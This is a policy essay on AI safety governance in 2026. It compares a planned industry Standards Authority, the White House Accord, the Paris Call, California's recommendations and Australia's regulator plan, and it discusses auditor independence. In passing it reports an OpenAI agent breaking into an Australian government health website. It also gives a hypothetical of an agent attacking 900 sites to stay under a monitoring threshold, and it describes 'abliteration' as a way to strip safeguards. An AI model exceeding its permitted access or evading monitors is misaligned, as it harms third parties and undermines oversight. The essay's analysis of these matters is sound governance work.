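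Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but still propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington leads better. Supervised talks make sense as a temporary measure because technical problems can't always wait for Congress, but they would need clear limits. Mondaq recommends that companies define any joint project narrowly, limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information, keep making their own decisions, and check whether the project shuts others out. An outside supervisor could enforce those limits by setting the agenda, attending every meeting, and stopping any discussion of launch dates.

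An American antitrust waiver would not exempt companies that sell AI worldwide from European competition law. That law allows some restrictive agreements if they promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, but European authorities would decide for themselves whether an agreement qualifies.

### From joint tests to limits on pace

Joint testing and shared warnings pose the least risk to competition. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each remained free to decide what to release and when. Companies also keep that freedom when they warn each other about a jailbreak. The risk rises when a company tells its competitors what an unreleased model can do, because they learn how quickly they need to respond.

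Common release conditions could do more for safety, since they could block the release of a dangerous model instead of only identifying it. They also let companies compete to meet the conditions sooner. Suppose every developer has to pass the same security test, and Company A passes after 20 days while Company B needs 60. A can release its model 40 days earlier and profit from being better at safety. If they had agreed to a fixed delay of 60 days, A would have gained nothing by finishing early.

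Competitors can misuse a common standard, though. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote an influential safety code and vote to keep plastic pipe out of it. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt this tactic from antitrust law. A requirement that developers be able to withdraw any model after release would similarly exclude open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. The requirement might be justified on safety grounds, but makers of closed models shouldn't be the only ones to decide that.

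Agreed limits on the pace of AI development could bring the largest safety benefit, because every company would gain time without falling behind. They also most closely resemble an ordinary agreement to restrict output. American courts won't enforce an illegal agreement, so a company that kept its promise could not sue one that broke it.

| Form of cooperation | Possible safety benefit | Competitive danger | Likely position under US law |
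|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Finds faults that the developer missed | Low, if testers don't learn about launch plans | Usually lawful |
| Sharing warnings | Lets other companies fix a weakness before someone exploits it | Low for jailbreaks, higher for unreleased capabilities | Usually lawful if limited to technical information |
| Common release conditions | Can hold back a dangerous model | Moderate, since they can exclude rivals or become a ceiling | Courts would probably weigh benefits against harms |
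| Agreed limits on pace | Gives every company more time for safety work | High, since competitors directly restrict what they produce | Courts might condemn them outright without a law or exemption |

The last two rows can overlap. If companies agree to release no model until they can prove that it will never deceive its testers, they have in effect agreed to stop releasing models, because nobody yet knows how to prove that. To judge such an agreement, a court would need to know who chose the test, whether they thought anyone could pass it, and who could change it.

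## Who would control the newest bodies and pledges

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet decided who would choose the tests at their planned standards body. The same question of control applies to two joint pledges that AI companies signed in the autumn of 2026, the White House Accord and the Paris Call. A coalition's founders can choose whether to let outsiders overrule them.

### How the planned body lost its public supervisor

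The Standards Authority for Frontier AI began as a proposal for a body with federal oversight. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the United States to create a body like FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Most of the money would probably come from industry.

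The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. Its developer would hand it over for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. The body would consult developers on the early tests but later write secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

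Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis added that the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis had some reason to expect the government's support for his proposed watchdog. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), officials privately admitted that they could not leave AI entirely alone, because fears of cyberattacks had already forced them to improvise rules twice that summer. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis called what he was hearing from the administration "very positive" and hoped the watchdog would be working by the end of the year. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that three days after he published his plan, Bloomberg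 reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

Officials drafted an executive order. It stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly objected, as 李 reported in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the delay to a lack of support inside the administration. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have shared the two executives' doubts.

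OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight.

This history weakens the suspicion that the three companies designed the Authority to prevent federal regulation. They had asked for a supervised body, and the heads of two other companies helped to stop it. But the current plan would constrain its founders much less than the original. Hassabis had proposed a federal overseer and, eventually, a legal duty to pass the tests, and neither appears in accounts of the current plan.

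The better-sourced reports describe the Authority as still a plan. Its name is provisional, and its founders hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Some news aggregators have claimed that it has already launched, but we should treat it as a plan until the founders publish a charter or appoint a chief executive.

### What the Standards Authority would do and who is outside it

According to 李, the companies' working group wants the Authority to do four things:

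- Support outside testing of models before release.
- Set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Specify how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made.
- Certify independent auditors.

Specifying what the old promises mean could be very useful. For example, the Authority could set a common threshold for the Seoul promise to stop when risks become intolerable, so that outsiders could see which companies had crossed it. The danger is that companies would negotiate a threshold so lenient that all of them could comfortably stay within it.

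The working group has not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but insiders doubt that it has enough money or expertise, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Congress could fix that by giving the centre more money, which would leave the testing in public hands. Any central tester would also need excellent security. A body with early access to every developer's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations paper.

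The founders are also looking for people to run the Authority. The names under discussion for chief executive or chair include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The working group had not formally approached everyone on its list by late September. For scientific adviser it has considered Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

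These are serious candidates, and the mix suggests that the founders want support from both parties. But Christiano's seat would give him a duty to an organisation tied to one of the companies under review, and METR might want the Authority to certify it as an auditor. Either of them could resolve the conflict by giving up the other post, but the Authority would need a rule requiring this.

Membership is the most contested part of the plan. 李 reports that the founders don't expect Meta or most open-weight developers to come under the first round of assessments, though the Authority's standards could apply to them later. Some people in the industry fear that open-weight developers will have no part in writing those standards.

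Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Authority counts a model as frontier if it scores at least 80 on its benchmarks. The best closed models score 90 and the best open-weight model scores 76. Three closed developers spend a year writing the standards, while the open-weight developer has no duties and no vote. When its next model scores 82, the open-weight developer has to follow rules that its competitors wrote, and it can't refuse if Congress has made the standards compulsory by then.

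Aidan Gomez of Cohere made this objection before the plan became public. He accepted that AI needs rules but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting," as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Hassabis's original proposal partly met the objection by giving open-source representatives seats on the board, but it is unclear whether the current plan does.

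One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to people's worries by setting up a new organisation, without solving the problem. The Forum already brings the Authority's three founders together to develop safety practices. The Authority will add something only if it can do what the Forum can't, such as refuse to certify a weak auditor or report that a member has failed a test.

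### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves each company to control itself. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. (He has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign it.

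The text is two pages long and asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models for four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine sets out:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
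- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

This resembles how large companies check their accounts, and it would catch some failures. If a company's monitoring system had been switched off for a month, the auditor should notice. But the auditor judges only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a control alerts staff when an AI agent contacts more than 1,000 outside websites in an hour, an agent that attacks 900 would set off no alarm, and the auditor could truthfully report that the control worked.

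The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, responded that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

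Zuckerberg, who had opposed a regulator, may have signed the Accord because its signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That is close to Meta's position that neither a private nor a public body should govern AI and that each company should answer for its products. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but the Accord doesn't let any of them overrule another.

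In October Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted a charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Its main job, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI, so it has to weigh safety against that goal.

Members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December, and the White House announced several dates, which The Standard lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its internal controls, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that January date to review compliance with the Accord.

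The dates make the Accord easier to check than most of the joint promises so far, because whether a company has an auditor on December 31 is a yes-or-no question. Their order is odd, though, since the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, and a board committee could meet to review compliance on the day the company finishes writing those standards. Outsiders can check the auditor deadline only if each company names its auditor.

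### The Paris Call

The governments that signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026 also made promises, and the text gives public authorities a larger role than the Accord does. The signatories commit to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The practical effect depends on the country. The European Union has authorities and a law for advanced models, while the United States has no federal agency with general power over them.

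Governments, researchers and developers also agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. This could be the most valuable promise in the text. If one developer now reports that its model gives "limited" help with biological weapons and another reports that its model stays below an internal threshold, readers can't tell which model is more dangerous.

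The frontier developers' own promises are more qualified:

- They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with "existing practices and arrangements".
- They will build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- They will work on clear internal governance with adequate resources and independent oversight.

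A developer that gives outside testers two days with a finished model could keep its promise by calling that its existing practice. The shutdown commitment is stronger because it covers models that only staff use, and several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests. But it doesn't cover downloaded copies of open-weight models.

For open-weight models, the developers only acknowledge that people can remove a model's safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which disables its tendency to refuse requests. The same clause calls for signatories to preserve the benefits of open-weight development. Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them, both signed. We can't tell how much they influenced the wording, but closed developers writing alone might have produced a less even-handed text.

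Official lists of the signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine countries and nine companies. The Canadian government's list, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), has six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups. Together, the lists name nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and ten companies. The Call remains open to new signatories, which may explain some of the difference. Executives of seven companies attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so reports that seven companies took part may refer to attendance.

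Who did not sign matters more than exactly how many did. BetaKit reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, so the US government was at least willing to listen. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI are on either list for Paris. Several of the other signatories don't compete to build the most advanced AI. Synthesia, for example, makes videos with artificial presenters.

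Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the contents of the Call, but that it would never work without regulators who follow up. The Call doesn't settle how follow-up would work, since the signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Governments could add enforcement through their own laws, and two announced plans to do so within days of the meeting.

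### Public alternatives in California and Australia

On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for strengthening California's AI safety laws. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would need independent testing during training, development and deployment, as well as verified procedures for shutting a model down. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown, according to Random Lengths News.

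The governor's expert advisers included Gillian Hadfield, one of the three authors who argued in 2019 for cooperation between developers. Her involvement suggests that cooperation and regulation can coexist.

California has enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills on auditors, and Newsom has told state agencies to implement both quickly. If they do, California could have a public list of auditors at about the time the Standards Authority hopes to start certifying its own.

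The rest of the Californian plan still needs legislation, and Congress could override it. The plan also raises the exclusion argument again, because the announcement calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies" must follow, whereas SB 53 places its main duties on very large developers. Unless legislators restore that limit, a small start-up would have to pay for audits designed for a frontier laboratory.

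Australia's government announced its plan on 10 November, the day after the Paris meeting. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health website, and the government released a review of the incident on the same day. It intends to create a regulator for frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia. As Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains, companies would have to:

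- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- report incidents to the government rapidly;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- adapt when the standards change.

"Significant penalties" would back these duties, but the government has not set the amounts or defined a frontier company, a serious risk or a reportable incident. It is still considering whether to limit how regulators can use information that a company volunteers. Such a limit would encourage companies to report near misses, as the aviation programmes encourage pilots to do, but would make some careless companies harder to punish.

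The plan's reach is also limited. A regulator can threaten to keep a company out of the Australian market, which is far smaller than the American one. A developer might prefer to leave, and an agent it was training in California could still break into an Australian website.

### The five designs compared

| | Standards Authority | White House Accord | Paris Call | California's recommendations | Australia's plan |
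|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The Authority, under leaders its founders are choosing | Each company, with joint standards to follow | National authorities; signatories build a common framework for evaluation | The state | Parliament and the government |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The Authority certifies auditors; choice and payment undecided | Each company hires its own | Not specified | Auditors would come under state rules; payment unclear | Undecided |
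| What is published? | Not announced | Plans for internal controls; audit reports go to the board | Capabilities, risks and non-sensitive test results | Safety frameworks, under existing law | Safety and security frameworks |
| What happens to a violator? | Not announced | No legal penalty | No penalty in the text | Possible emergency shutdown, besides existing fines | "Significant penalties", amounts undecided |
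| Who may join or is covered? | Undecided; Meta and most open-weight developers probably outside at first | Six signatories | Open to new signatories | "All AI companies" | Frontier companies operating in Australia, not yet defined |
| Who can overrule it? | No public body, under the current plan | Nobody within the Accord | Nobody at international level; each authority at home | Courts, legislators and Congress | Courts and Parliament |

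The three voluntary designs have no penalties so far. The two public ones would have penalties but aren't law yet, so none of the five can currently stop a signatory from releasing a dangerous model.

### Auditors, votes and access

Small choices about how auditors are paid can decide whether they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer pays an auditor $5 million a year and the auditor expects to keep the work for four more years if its reports are favourable. An unfavourable report would cost it $20 million in lost fees. Approving weak controls would cost it $100 million in lawsuits and lost business if a disaster followed, but with a 10% chance of disaster, the expected cost is only $10 million. The auditor therefore does better financially by approving. If a public agency assigned auditors and paid them from a compulsory levy, an auditor would lose no fees by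 reporting unfavourably.

Four economists, including Esther Duflo, tested this idea in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Checking an AI auditor would be harder because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, but AI companies could still copy the rules on assignment and pay.

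The White House Accord takes the opposite approach by having each company hire its own auditor. The Council on Foreign Relations paper compares companies that pay their own evaluators to bond issuers that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that only neutral funders, not AI companies, pay for writing the standards, though industry could still fund shared testing equipment. Companies would lose their financial influence over the definition of "safe", and the public wouldn't have to pay for all the equipment.

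Control also depends on the voting rules. Suppose the Standards Authority has nine directors, three of them from the founding companies. If a simple majority can tighten a standard, the six outsiders can do it over the founders' objections, but if tightening takes seven votes, the three founders can block it together. The founding companies may therefore keep control even when outsiders hold most of the seats. They may also keep it if each supplies a third of the budget and can withdraw the money after losing a vote.

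Finally, evaluators need access that a company can't take away. Companies now grant access one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. An evaluator that expects to need permission for the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. Anthropic's embedded evaluators face less of this pressure, though Anthropic could still end the programme. A legal right of access, like the one Australia proposes, would stop companies from withdrawing access.

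A coalition could adopt most of these protections without waiting for a government. Its founders could assign auditors by lottery, pay several years' fees in advance, give outsiders enough votes to tighten the rules, and publish every failed test. They would find it harder to bind a company that leaves. Only a public authority can do that, unless insurers or large customers refuse to deal with companies outside the coalition.

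### Why the founders want to start before there is a law

Hassabis argues that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it and that commercial and political competition leaves too little time to make it safe. He wants a body that can revise its tests every few months, because models soon master old benchmarks. Legislators rarely work that fast. Congress had been making slow progress before the midterm elections, and the White House had told the companies to agree on standards first.

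He also has a good technical reason for a voluntary stage. A voluntary trial could reveal in a month that a biological safety test treats harmless questions about vaccines as dangerous. If a law already required every model to pass that test, companies would have to make their models worse to comply, and legislators might need a year to correct the mistake.

This is a reason to give the trial an end date. Hassabis wrote that a legal requirement "could quickly follow" once the tests had proved reliable, but did not say who would judge that or by when. The Accord says, more vaguely, that "it may make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time. If the companies decide when their own tests are good enough to become compulsory, they can keep them voluntary indefinitely. A date set in advance would help, as the Seoul deadline did for safety frameworks.

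The founders also have preferences about the eventual law. Axios reported in July that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted the United States to set the terms, rather than a patchwork of states or rival countries. Amodei has since accepted that states may go further than a federal minimum. If the other founders don't agree, they could present the Standards Authority to Congress as a reason to block California's plan. Supporting both the Authority and California's plan would demand more of them, and would be much stronger evidence that they want rules that bind them.
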